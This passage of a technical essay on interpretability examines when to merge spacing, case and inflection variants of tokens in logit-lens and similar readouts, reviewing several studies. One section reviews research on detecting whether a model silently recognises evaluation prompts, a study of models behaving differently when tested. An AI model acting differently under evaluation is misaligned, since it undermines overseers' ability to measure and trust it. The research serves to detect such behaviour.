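The remaining drop in performance was largest for rare tokens. In a run where only half of the vocabulary had twins, surprisal (−ln p) rose by 0.018 for tokens with a twin and by 0.012 for the rest. A model that only counted word sequences would have lost nothing on the output side, because the counts of two twins add up to the original count. But a transformer has a separate unembedding row for each twin, and each row receives half the updates. A rare form such as " RIVER" should have the same problem. It may rank low in a top-token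 list because its row is poorly trained, even if the direction has nothing to do with capitals, which is another reason to distrust the mean as a pooling rule.

### Real variants

If real variants behaved like the twins, merging them would improve prediction. Merging by space, case and plural together removes 29% of the entries. Schäfer and colleagues expected projected perplexity to fall by about 0.2 with this merger, but it rose by more than 1. Each figure below is an average of four runs. Only figures in the same row are comparable, because each merger changes the prediction task.

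| Merged by | Entries merged | Ordinary model, forms summed | Model trained on merged text | Merged text, with form marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 10% | 21.80 | 22.14 | 21.92 |
| Case | 12% | 21.50 | 21.87 | 21.45 |
| Plural | 8% | 21.56 | 21.82 | 21.59 |
| All three | 29% | 20.99 | 22.08 | 21.15 |

Each single merger raised perplexity as much as training on 5% to 10% less data. Schäfer and colleagues give the same range for the combined merger, but by their own figures the equivalent loss is more than 10%, since the ordinary model reached 21.76 with 90% of the data, well below the combined merger's 22.08. How much more is hard to tell, because one of the reference values may be wrong. Removing 5% of the data raises perplexity by about 0.2 under each single merger but by 0.57 under the combined one.

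The input embeddings of real variants were also less alike, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.4 for all three types. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that the model has learned differences in meaning. Rarity may explain part of the gap, because when they made one twin rarer than the other, the similarity depended mainly on how often the rarer one occurred, and real variants often differ this much in frequency. But if rarity explained the whole gap, merging the variants should have improved prediction by pooling their occurrences, and it made prediction worse.

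Merging variants seems to harm prediction more by changing the text the model reads than by changing the tokens it has to predict. Schäfer and colleagues merged only half of the variant pairs and compared the two halves. For spacing variants, surprisal rose by 0.014 for merged tokens and by 0.010 for tokens left separate. For case and plural variants, the halves differed by only 0.001. Surprisal thus rose almost as much for the separate tokens as for the merged ones, presumably because the text before them had lost information. The small extra rise for merged tokens may occur because a single unembedding row has to suit the contexts of both forms. The experiment did not completely separate the effects of reading merged tokens from those of predicting them, so this division is approximate.

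Putting the information back supports the same explanation. The model in the last column of the table still has one embedding per merged word, but it adds a learned vector to the input wherever the original token was not the canonical form. For the case merger, one vector marks every word that had a capital. The combined merger uses three vectors, one for each type of difference. With a single merger, the marked model did about as well as the ordinary one, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. With all three, the vectors recovered 0.93 of the 1.09 points lost, but the marked model was still significantly worse than the ordinary one. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that pairs of the same type differ in too many ways for one vector to capture. The spacing results fit this suggestion, since the vector recovered the smallest share of the loss there, and many spacing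 pairs consist of a word and a fragment of an unrelated word.

The plural figures need separate caution because the rule of dropping a final "s" makes mistakes. It falsely merges "news" with "new", and it also merges verb forms such as " runs" and " run". It fails to merge "men" with "man", and it turns "ladies" into "ladie", which matches nothing useful. Schäfer and colleagues checked the output by hand and found it generally acceptable. Still, falsely merging two common words probably does more harm than correctly merging a plural, so the rise from 21.56 to 21.82 may overstate the effect of merging real plurals. It also doesn't measure the effect of full lemmatization, which would merge " walked" and " walking" as well.

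### Merging before training and merging in a readout

Merging the variants in a top-token list combines forms that the model learned separately. Projected perplexity does the same with an ordinary model, which predicted merged words better than the model trained on them (20.99 against 22.08). Adding up the probabilities of a word's forms is therefore a good way to estimate the next word from a final state, and the poor results of merged training are not evidence against doing so.

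The results show that the form of a word carries information that the model uses. Some directions may therefore represent the form. Suppose a direction promotes " rivers", " lakes" and " mountains", and is active whenever the subject of a sentence is plural. Merging would turn the list into "river", "lake" and "mountain" and suggest the label "landscape", which would give a reader no reason to expect that the direction is also active on " taxes". For a direction that is active on any mention of a river, the same merger would do no harm. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because it measures the average loss over all tokens. The combined merger added about 0.05 to an average loss of 3.04, which could reflect a small effect almost everywhere or a large effect in a few places.

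The perplexities also show roughly how evenly a final prediction is divided among variants. The ordinary model had a perplexity of 21.9 on exact tokens and 20.99 on merged words. The ratio, 0.96, is the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the correct form, given the correct word. Tokens without variants count as 1 and raise this figure, but the form is evidently predictable from context most of the time. In real final predictions, unlike in the invented river list, one variant will usually hold nearly all of the word's readout mass, although the others can still take up places among the top tokens with tiny probabilities. A fixed direction has no context to determine the form, so its score is more likely to be spread over several variants.

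### Larger models and the unembedding rows

Schäfer and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to models of current size, or to languages other than English. In *Vocab Diet*, Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025) merged variants in already trained models, including Llama 3 8B, which is about 80 times the size Schäfer and colleagues used. They removed roughly 10,000 vocabulary entries that differed from a base word by capitalization or inflection. They replaced each with the base word's vector plus a vector shared by all words of that form, for both input and output. They kept forms with and without a leading space separate, and trained only the shared vectors.

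The average score on nine sets of English tasks fell from 62.9 to 62.1, but individual scores varied much more. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which requires exact answers to factual questions, dropped from 66.5 to 58.2, while the score on a small version of HellaSwag rose by 6.9 points. Reif and colleagues suspect that the model's last layers still promote the exact form and distinguish it from the base word, a distinction that is harder to express with the reduced vocabulary. Their test resembles the models with marked forms, since it keeps the information about form. They also kept the original entries for words that the model failed to recognize from the combined vectors, so the merged words were the easier ones. In a later version of the paper, Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2026) add models trained from the start with such a vocabulary. They report that this freed 10% to 40% of the entries with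 minimal effects on task performance.

A model can become clearly worse at prediction while its task scores drop only slightly. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared bits per byte with performance on four benchmarks across 85 models that differed mainly in their tokenizers. The correlations ranged from +0.02 to −0.30, so even the strongest explained less than a tenth of the variation in scores. *Vocab Diet* therefore shows that a larger model can work with merged entries if it still has information about the form, but not that the form is unimportant for prediction. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* also removed duplicates while keeping the information about spacing and case, and found better prediction in English and Russian, but not in Korean.

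Spacing can affect current models even when the input is a single word. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) scored embedding models, which turn a text into one vector, on how closely their similarity ratings for word pairs matched human judgments. Adding spaces around the words raised a Qwen model's score by 0.21 on one test and lowered that of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large by 0.17 on another. Some models gave identical results with and without the spaces. The proposed explanation is that the models' tokenizers treat spaces differently.

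Whether two variants appear together in a top-token list depends on how similar their unembedding rows are, and none of these results measures that. The cosine similarity of 0.4 is between input embeddings. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar two random tokens are, because all the vectors in a table may point partly in the same direction. The choice of cosine is probably less important, since *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found nearly identical correlations with word meaning using two other distance measures.

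*Probability Signature* (2025) gives some reason to expect the two tables to differ. It relates a token's input embedding to the tokens that tend to follow it, and its unembedding row to the tokens that tend to precede it. Similar nouns follow "The" and " the", but "The" usually starts a sentence, while " the" often comes after a verb or preposition. Their input embeddings should therefore be more alike than their unembedding rows. With " river" and " rivers", the contexts differ on both sides: "a" comes before one and "many" before the other, and the verbs after them differ too. Some models use the same matrix for both tables, so each row reflects both kinds of context. In other models, the similarity of two tokens' input embeddings is a poor guide to the similarity of the tokens' unembedding rows. A better way to find how strongly variants move together in a particular readout is to compute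 cosines between that model's own unembedding rows and compare them with the cosines for unrelated words of similar frequency.

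## Capitalization and inflection as directions of their own

A direction can represent a grammatical form, like the invented one for plural subjects, if the unembedding rows of different words change with the form in the same way. For example, if the difference between the rows for " walk" and " walked" points the same way as the difference between the rows for " jump" and " jumped", that shared direction represents the past tense. Replacing its top tokens with their lemmas would remove the only thing they have in common, which is the strongest reason not to merge variants by default.

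### A word part and a form part

The simplest model of these differences treats the row for an inflected form as a sum:

u(walked) ≈ u(walk) + u(past)

Reif and colleagues, who used this model to shrink vocabularies, calculate the past-tense vector by subtracting the base form's row from the past form's row for every verb where both forms are single tokens, then averaging the differences. They calculate a capitalization vector in the same way, so the vector for "Walked" is the sum of the vectors for "walk", past tense and capitalization.

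A token's score is the dot product of its row with the direction d, so the score splits up as well:

score(walked) ≈ d · u(walk) + d · u(past)

The first term is the word part, which all forms of "walk" share. The second is the form part, which the past forms of all verbs share. With a for word parts and b for form parts, the score of word w in form f is

score(w, f) ≈ a(w) + b(f)

Averaging a word's scores over all forms gives its word part plus a constant that is the same for every word, so these averages show which words the direction gives higher scores. Likewise, averaging a form's scores over all words shows which forms it gives higher scores. Only differences among word parts or among form parts are meaningful, because adding 1 to every word part and subtracting 1 from every form part would leave all the scores unchanged.

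Here are invented scores for three verbs in three forms:

| | Base | Past | -ing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 0.9 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| jump | 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| paint | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The additive model fits well. For "walked" it predicts 1.9 + 2.8 − 1.5 = 3.2, and the actual score is 3.3. The three highest tokens are "walked", "jumped" and "painted". "Past tense" is a better label for the direction than "physical activities", because form accounts for 89% of the variance in the nine scores and the choice of word for 11%. The averages for the forms differ by up to 2.2, and those for the words by at most 0.8. Someone who saw only the lemmatized tokens, "walk", "jump" and "paint", might choose "physical activities".

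If the additive model held exactly and every word had every form, the sum, the maximum and the mean would all rank the words in the same order, because every word would have the same form parts. All three rules would also discard the form. But in real vocabularies, some forms have no single token. If "painted" were split into two tokens, the average for "paint" would drop from 1.1 to 0.45, even though the word's own part of the score would be unchanged. Comparing words only in the forms they share avoids this. In both the base form and the -ing form, "paint" scores 0.6 below the average of the other two verbs.

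### How well the parts add up in real models

Reif and colleagues tested whether models understand vectors built this way. They took the input embedding of a base word, added the vector for a form, and inserted the result into a prompt consisting of one placeholder repeated several times. If the model continued the prompt with "walked", they counted the vector for "walk" plus past tense as a success. They also ran each vector through the first ten layers and counted a success if the state after any of them passed the same test. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

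| Form | Single-token words, embedding | Single-token words, first ten layers | Split words, embedding | Split words, first ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | 92% | 96% | 30% | 56% |
| -ing form | 83% | 93% | 17% | 34% |
| Capitalization | 80% | 89% | 72% | 85% |
| Past tense | 71% | 81% | 9% | 29% |
| Comparative adjective | 40% | 83% | 3% | 36% |
| Derived word, such as "walkable" | 31% | 45% | 0% | 3% |

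Split words are a harder test because the model never received them as a single vector in training. Capitalization still works for most of them, and inflection for a minority. Derived words almost always fail, and the model often produces the base word instead. The figures for single-token words are somewhat too high because the average difference includes those same words. This effect is large when there are few words. For example, the suffix "-ic" scored 100% on the only two single-token examples and 4% on about 400 split words.

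Some forms carried over better in other languages. In Spanish, tested with EuroLLM 9B, the embedding-level success rate for split words was 60% for adjectives and 35% for verbs, against 4% and 16% in English. Reif and colleagues suspect that a model uses shared vectors more when its vocabulary contains fewer whole words of a language. A comparison of 13 models supports this: those with about 8,000 to 10,000 English words in their vocabularies, such as Llama 2 and Mistral, generally followed the additive model more closely than those with about 40,000, such as Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 9B. Larger vocabularies seem to lead models to store inflected forms separately. Reif and colleagues stress that these models may encode just as much grammar, but represent less of it as a constant difference between vectors.

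All these figures are for input embeddings, whereas a top-token list depends on unembedding rows. Some indirect evidence suggests that the additive model is less reliable for unembedding rows. When Reif and colleagues replaced both the input and unembedding tables with sums, restoring the original entries of words that had failed the test raised the average benchmark score by 1.6 points. When they replaced only the input table, restoring those entries made no difference. Their explanation is that later layers can correct a slightly wrong input vector. An error in an unembedding row directly changes the token's score.

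Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, studied the rows themselves, using Llama 2 7B. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen", and their pairs include words that differ only in capitalization or inflection. For the two members of a pair, the softmax denominators cancel, which leaves

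ln(P(walked) / P(walk)) = h · (u(walked) − u(walk))

where h is the normalized final state. If the differences for all verbs are positive multiples of a single vector g, the right-hand side equals α (h · g), where the positive number α depends on the verb. One direction then determines whether the model prefers the past form, whatever the verb.

This condition is weaker than the one Reif and colleagues use, because it requires the differences to be parallel but allows their lengths to vary. In the table of invented scores, the past form exceeds the base form by 2.4 for "walk", 2.0 for "jump" and 2.2 for "paint", which is compatible with parallel differences but not with identical ones. More generally, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the claim that models represent concepts linearly as a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations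 they treat as the same. For labeling, the weaker condition is enough to recognize a form direction, because the favoured form still scores higher for every verb.

Park, Choe and Veitch took their pairs from a word-analogy dataset and found that the differences within a concept's pairs are more parallel to the concept's direction than the differences between randomly paired words. They also reported that unrelated concepts have orthogonal directions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. This weakens orthogonality as evidence of meaning, but the comparison with random pairs doesn't depend on orthogonality. A bigger limitation is that they used Llama 2, which has one of the small vocabularies in which Reif and colleagues found the additive model to work best, so the result may not carry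 over fully to newer models.

Park and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with cosines between unembedding rows. One can multiply every row by an invertible matrix and transform the internal states to compensate. All the probabilities stay the same, but the cosines change, so training alone doesn't determine them. Their alternative to the ordinary dot product of two rows is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov⁻¹ v

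where Cov is the covariance matrix of all the rows in the vocabulary. They derive this from the requirement that concepts which can vary independently should be orthogonal, but several other formulas meet the requirement too. A table of scores avoids the problem, because the transformation leaves each token's score unchanged.

Word and form also appear to be separable inside the model, before the unembedding. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) transformed internal states of Llama 2 7B with the weights of two kinds of attention head, one that copies word meanings and one that copies literal tokens. States transformed with the token-copying weights supported arithmetic such as "coding" − "code" + "dance" = "dancing". The meaning-copying weights supported "Athens" − "Greece" + "China" = "Beijing", and raised accuracy on such problems from 47%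 with the raw states to 80%. A direction taken from the token-copying part of a state is therefore a poor candidate for merging, since much of what it holds is the exact form.

### Neurons and features that promote a class of tokens

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) had already found single neurons with this kind of role. They compared models that differed only in their random starting weights and looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in all of them. Some respond to a particular letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. They also found a large family of late-layer neurons that promote or suppress a class of tokens, such as second-person pronouns or single-digit numbers. One neuron lowers the probability of every number from 1700 to 2050, the range in which most years fall.

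A top-token list can't show what a suppressing neuron does, with or without merging, because the tokens it affects are at the bottom of the ranking. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, therefore examined the scores of all tokens. They projected dictionary features from layer 8 of GPT-2 small onto the vocabulary and described the shape of each distribution. In a typical feature, most scores form a bell curve and a few related tokens stand out at the top. A longer tail indicates that the feature promotes a class of tokens if it is on the high side, or suppresses one if it is on the low side.

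Some features had two separate humps instead. Bloom and Lin were surprised to find that the humps corresponded to whether a token starts with a space and whether it starts with a capital. Feature 4467, for example, promotes tokens without a leading space. This was clear once they plotted tokens with and without a space separately, but it was not obvious from the feature's standard summary page, which shows the highest-scoring tokens and some activating texts. Stripping the spaces before reading the tokens would have made the pattern impossible to find.

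### Testing whether a class is enriched

To search for such features automatically, Bloom and Lin borrowed a test from biology, where researchers use it to find out whether a known group of genes is unusually active. The test requires a set of tokens chosen in advance, such as all tokens that start with a capital, and a ranking of the vocabulary by the feature's scores. It goes down the ranking with a running total that starts at zero, rises at each token in the set and falls at each token outside it. In the simplest version, with m tokens in the set and N in the vocabulary, the steps are

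+1/m for a token in the set, and −1/(N − m) for any other token

so the total ends at zero. The enrichment score is the total's greatest distance from zero. It is high and positive if the set is concentrated near the top, and strongly negative if it is concentrated near the bottom.

Ranked by the nine invented scores, the tokens begin with "walked", "jumped", "painted", "walking", "jumping" and "walk". For the set of past forms, the running total rises by 1/3 three times and reaches 1, the highest possible value. For the set of forms of "walk", it goes 0.33, 0.17, 0, 0.33, 0.17, 0.5 and then falls, so the set's score is 0.5. Of the 84 ways to place three tokens among nine ranks, only one gives a score of 1, while 29 (about 1 in 3) give at least 0.5. The past tense is therefore enriched well beyond chance, but "walk" is not.

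Bloom and Lin built some sets of tokens from spelling: those that start with a space (33,135), those that start with a capital (16,777), those all in capitals (2,775), digits and punctuation. They built others from parts of speech, which a program assigned to the words. They ran the tests on the 5,000 features whose distributions had the longest tails on the high side.

The highest tokens for feature 89 suggested too narrow a label. They consisted of a space and two capital letters, but the test showed enrichment for all-capital tokens in general, and the texts that activated the feature supported the broader label. Converting the list to lowercase would have left short strings with no visible connection. Feature 5382 had the highest score in the verb tests, for the -ing form. It did not promote " Viking", "Ring" or "String", which the tagging program had wrongly classed as verbs, so it separated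 -ing verbs from other words better than the program did.

The test can mislead when sets overlap. Feature 18006 scored highly for both past tenses and past participles, which are often the same token in English, as with " pledged". Telling the two apart would require verbs whose forms differ, such as "began" and "begun". A high score also doesn't show when a feature is active. Bloom and Lin found one feature that promoted boys' names much more than girls' names. The tokens it promoted also included "Mr", and in the texts they looked at, it was often active on punctuation after "he" or "his", so "boys' names" would not have accurately described what activates it.

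Bloom and Lin did not calculate how likely each score was to arise by chance. Testing five spelling sets on 5,000 features makes 25,000 comparisons, so a threshold that scores exceed by chance 1% of the time would produce about 250 false positives. The individual examples are more convincing than the scores alone, because Bloom and Lin checked them against the full distribution of tokens and, in several cases, the activating texts.

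### Labels based on activating text

Labeling directions by the texts that activate them also reveals some that ignore a word's form and some that depend on it. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) used independent component analysis, which searches for directions along which the distribution of the model's states is as far as possible from a bell curve. The idea is that a direction tied to a specific pattern will usually be strongly active on a few tokens and nearly inactive on the rest. Expert annotators labeled 150 of these directions, drawn at random from GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. For the 127 labels given with high confidence, a second expert wrote new prompts, some that should activate the direction and some that should not, and suggested a more precise label where possible.

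| First label | Suggested label | Model | Variants covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | change / changes / changed | Gemma 2 2B | several inflections of one word |
| Move | move / moved / moving | Gemma 2 2B | several inflections of one word |
| Where | where / Where token | Qwen 3.5 2B | both capitalizations of one word |
| As (Capitalized) | capitalized As token | Qwen 3.5 2B | one capitalization of one word |
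| Ongoing -ing | progressive/ongoing -ing form | GPT-2 small | one inflection of many words |
| Sentence start | sentence-initial capitalized token | GPT-2 small | one capitalization of many words |

Merging would give faithful labels for the first three directions but not for the last three. By a hand count, at least nine of the suggested labels are of the first kind, listing several inflections of one word, such as "get / got / gotten" and "try / trying / tries". Lemmatizing would be right for these, although one cannot tell from the labels whether every form activates the direction equally.

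Many other labels name a single token, such as "very token" and "without token", and leave it unclear whether other spellings count. One example is "after token", the label of a direction in GPT-2 small. Liu and Han print two sentences that activate this direction, both with a lowercase "after" mid-sentence. They show that "when" and "through" in the same position don't activate it, but they don't include "After" at the start of a sentence. A pair of prompts that differ only in capitalization would settle the question.

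The same method, applied to Qwen's input embeddings, shows that a word's vector can contain more than a base word and a grammatical form. "Queen" and "king" share a component labeled "Royal". "Queen" also has strong components for "Woman, Female" and for the letter Q, and "king" has one for the letter K. A direction could therefore promote a group of words because of their first letter. Lemmatizing would make this harder to see if it changed that letter, as it does when "went" becomes "go".

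### One word in many forms, or one form of many words

Before merging variants, a reader can group the tokens in a list by word and by form, then count the tokens in each group.

| | One form | Several forms |
|---|---|---|
| One word | "As", " As": keep the capital in the label | " change", " changes", " changed": merge |
| Many words | " having", " including", " taking": label the form | " river", " lakes", "Stream": merge, then look for the topic |

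Of the published lists described earlier, the Gemma list of refusal-related tokens from Cheng and colleagues belongs in the bottom-right cell, and merging its variants loses little information. Miyashita's direction 14, with its adverbs of stance, belongs in the bottom-left cell, and anyone labeling it should mention that they are adverbs.

When a form is common in the vocabulary, all the tokens in a short list can easily share it by chance. About 66% of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens start with a space and 33% start with a capital. If the five tokens in a list were independent random draws, all five would start with a space about one time in eight, but with a capital only about one time in 240. Related tokens aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a list full of capitals still deserves more attention than a list full of leading spaces.

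The count can also mislead because a list has a cutoff. A form may be missing because the direction doesn't promote it, because it ranks just below the cutoff, or because the vocabulary doesn't contain it. Looking up the scores of the missing variants distinguishes these cases. For "Ironically" in Miyashita's list, the variant to look up is the lowercase " ironically". The capital is incidental if the lowercase form scores almost as high, but the label should include it if the lowercase form scores far lower and the other adverbs show the same gap.

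## Adding up the spellings of a chosen word

Researchers can also look up particular tokens, as with the missing " ironically", to measure how much readout mass a word chosen in advance gets in each state, regardless of which tokens top the list. Leaving out a variant makes the total too low. In the invented river readout, counting only " river" would give 23%, although all forms of the word together have 72%. The error matters most in comparisons, because a set of tokens may capture nearly all of one word's mass and only part of another's.

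### English words inside Llama 2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, needed totals of this kind to compare languages. They asked whether Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English, works through English internally when the prompt is in another language. Each prompt had one obvious next word. In the translation task, for example, the prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, "fleur" (flower), followed only by an opening quotation mark. The researchers applied the logit lens at the last position of every layer and compared the probability of the Chinese word, 花, with that of "flower". In two other tasks, the model had to repeat a word or fill a gap in a sentence.

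Chinese was the simplest case, because they chose words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English. In the translation task, only about 55% of the French words, 43% of the German words and 13% of the Russian words were single tokens. Counting whole-word tokens would have left most Russian words with no probability at all. Wendler and colleagues therefore added up every token that could begin the word:

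P(word) = sum of p(t) over all tokens t that can start the word, with or without a leading space

For "flower" these are "f", "fl", "flow", " f", " fl", " flo", " flow" and " flower". For 花 they are the character itself and the first of the three bytes that encode it.

According to this list, Llama 2 has no entry for "flower" without a leading space, but a word that follows an opening quotation mark should have no space before it. To write the English word correctly there, the model would have to start with a fragment such as "fl" or "flow". In the example that Wendler and colleagues illustrate, the middle layers still rank "flower" first, and this must be the entry with the space. Those layers seem to promote the word before the model has selected a spelling that fits.

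Counting fragments can add probability that belongs to another word. The token "f" can begin any word starting with f that isn't a single token in the vocabulary, and a block of 4,096 character codes shares the first byte of 花. Wendler and colleagues discarded words that begin with the same token in both languages, such as "photograph" and "photographier". This stops one token from counting for both languages, but a fragment may still be the start of a third word. Their sum also includes spacing variants but not capitalized ones. If the model promoted " Flower" on its way to a German noun, which takes a capital, that probability would count for neither language.

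In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word's overtook it near the end. When the largest model, which has 80 layers, translated into Chinese, English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70 and Chinese dominated from layer 71 on.

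The sum for "flower" includes eight tokens and the sum for 花 includes two, but this imbalance can't explain the result. In the early layers the probabilities are close to uniform over 32,000 entries, so eight tokens would total about 0.025% and two about 0.006%. In the middle layers the entropy falls to 1 or 2 bits, equivalent to two to four equally likely tokens. The totals then depend mainly on a few high-probability tokens and hardly at all on how many low-probability ones are included.

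Most of a middle-layer state points in directions that barely affect the logits, so Wendler and colleagues suggest that it represents a concept in a form that happens to be closer to English tokens than to others. They don't conclude that the model first translates into English. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* later described features consistent with this suggestion. One responds to "water" in several languages and to common French words, and promotes "eau" and fragments that begin with "ea". Another has "limits", "Limit", "limit" and "lím" among its top tokens, so counting only one English spelling would miss much of what it promotes.

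In the repetition task, unlike in the other tasks, Chinese rose alongside English instead of after it. Wendler and colleagues suggest that this might be because every Chinese word had its own token. Their check on Estonian weakens this explanation, because Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers when the model repeated words, even though only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token. The sum may have contributed to the Estonian result, since the fragments that begin Estonian words also begin many other words. A check on Mistral 7B, a model from another developer, gave results consistent with those for Llama 2.

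### Evaluation words in a Jacobian-lens readout

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested whether readout mass can predict if a model treats a prompt as a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer when it does, which gave them a label for every prompt. They then applied the Jacobian lens to states from before the sign appeared, using these sets of tokens:

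| Set | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| One form | " evaluation" | " deployment" |
| Two forms | adds "evaluation" | adds "deployment" |
| Three forms | adds " Evaluation" | adds " Deployment" |
| Long list | 46 words, including "evaluated", "tests", "exam" and "fake" | 23 words, including "deployed", "users", "real" and "app" |

They also rebuilt a readout from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which compares "fictional" and "simulation" with 100 unrelated nouns. A set's score is the logarithm of its total readout mass, averaged over layers 24 to 58. Some readouts use only the evaluation score, and others subtract the score of the deployment or control words. There are 22 readouts in all.

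Donnelly and colleagues measured success by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC equals the chance that a random prompt with the sign scores higher than a random prompt without it. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. Suppose "evaluation" always had a tenth of the probability of " evaluation". Including it would multiply every total by 1.1 and leave the AUC exactly as it was. A further form helps only if it rises on prompts where the first form doesn't, as in these invented figures:

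| Prompt | Treated as a test | " evaluation" | "evaluation" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 3.0% | 0.3% | 3.3% |
| 2 | yes | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 3 | no | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | no | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

With " evaluation" alone, prompt 2 ranks below prompt 3. Three of the four "yes"/"no" pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 1 when both forms are used.

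It is not known whether real variants behave like this. The paper's tables give AUCs for only two of the 22 readouts, the long-list difference and the rebuilt two-word readout, so they don't isolate the effect of adding a second or third form. The long-list difference was the best readout at the most informative position, just before the model starts to reason, so none of the smaller sets had a higher median there. That result doesn't show how the smaller sets compare with each other.

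| Prompts | Long list, evaluation minus deployment | "fictional" and "simulation" |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations with chatbots) | 0.821 | 0.676 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.542 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with cues of testing) | 0.657 | 0.519 |
| Triggers (requests edited to hint at a test) | 0.516 | 0.446 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 |

The gap between the two columns is weak evidence for including more variants, because the lists also differ in meaning. The § sign appeared mostly on questions that look like exam items. The long list contains "exam", "benchmark" and "graded", while "fictional" and "simulation" better suit an invented scenario.

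Even 0.717 is probably too high, since it comes from the best of 22 readouts at the best of 11 positions, chosen with the same labels used to measure success. On Triggers, the result is indistinguishable from chance. On WildChat, the long list's AUC fell from 0.821 to 0.477 by the middle of the model's reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the readouts is reliable, and the other methods they tried did no better.

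One of their checks shows how a word list can score well for the wrong reason. Every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. At that position, the long list has an AUC of 0.975 and the two-word readout has one of 0.022, an almost perfect reversal. The state there reflects only the system prompt and one word of the question, so neither figure measures whether the model recognized a test.

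The two-word readout had done much better in its original setting, with an AUC of 0.853 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But the labels there came from another interpretability method, which describes internal states in sentences, and two readouts of the same states can agree and both be wrong. The original also averages the two words' log-probabilities, whereas Donnelly and colleagues describe their scores as the log of a total, in which the less probable word counts for much less.

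### "A" and " A" in multiple-choice tests

Many tests of language models ask for the letter of the right answer. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the program picks the letter with the highest next-token probability. Some researchers put a space after the colon and read off "A", "B", "C" and "D". Others leave the space out and read off " A", " B", " C" and " D". *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two methods on 15 models. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, every model scored 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points higher with the second method. The difference was statistically significant for 13 models.

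| Model | Accuracy with "A" | Accuracy with " A" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 63.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.2% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% |

Changing the form moved first place from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B, which gained more than 11% on HellaSwag. For most models, the letters' probabilities also matched accuracy more closely. With Gemma 3 4B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 7.4 to 1.7 points.

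These results compare variants from two different readouts. The prompt ends in a space with the first method and in a colon with the second, so the model's internal state changes along with the token being scored. A lone space before a letter is also unusual in tokenized text, which may explain the lower accuracy. Numbered options are a useful control because Llama 3.1 splits " 1" into a space and "1". Both methods therefore score the same token after the same prompt, and their accuracy is identical (62.2%).

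*Mind the Gap* doesn't try adding "A" and " A" together. Doing so would probably change little, because only one of the two forms fits after a given prompt ending. It would mainly protect a researcher who had picked the wrong form.

*OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, puts a space before each letter in the list of options so that the letter there and the letter in the answer are the same token. In *Mind the Gap*, adding a space in the option list didn't help Llama 3.1 8B when the program read " A". Accuracy was 63.3% with the space and 63.9% without it. For this model at least, using the same token in both places seems to matter less than choosing the form that normally follows "Answer:".

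### Which forms to include

For a final prediction, a researcher can find the right form by tokenizing the prompt together with a correct answer. Including the other spellings takes little effort and guards against missing the right one, as long as they are unambiguous. For a middle layer, the flower example suggests that the spelling with the most probability may not fit the position, so all spellings should count. They should also all count with the Jacobian lens, because its scores cover later positions as well as the next one. A state that inclines the model to write about evaluation could raise the scores of " evaluation" for the middle of a sentence, " Evaluation" for a title and "Evaluation" for the start of a line.

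The three-form set of Donnelly and colleagues lacks that last spelling and " evaluations". Inflections appear only in the long list, which also adds "exam", "fake" and dozens of other words, so even a full table of AUCs could not separate the effect of inflections from that of related words. An intermediate set with only the forms of "evaluate" and "evaluation" would separate the two.

The total should include inflections when the question is whether a state concerns evaluation, but not when it is whether the model will write the noun in the singular. The researcher should choose the set of spellings before seeing which one gives the best result, because trying several sets and keeping the best inflates its score.

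### Why control words need the same forms

A control word shows how much probability an unrelated word gets in the same state. If the chosen word has three forms in its set and the control has one, the sum gives the chosen word an advantage of up to ln 3, or about 1.1, which it reaches when all forms score equally. This advantage usually varies, so it can change the AUC, whereas a constant advantage would not affect it. In the invented figures below, "evaluation" and "recipe" are equally probable everywhere, and only the capitalization depends on the position.

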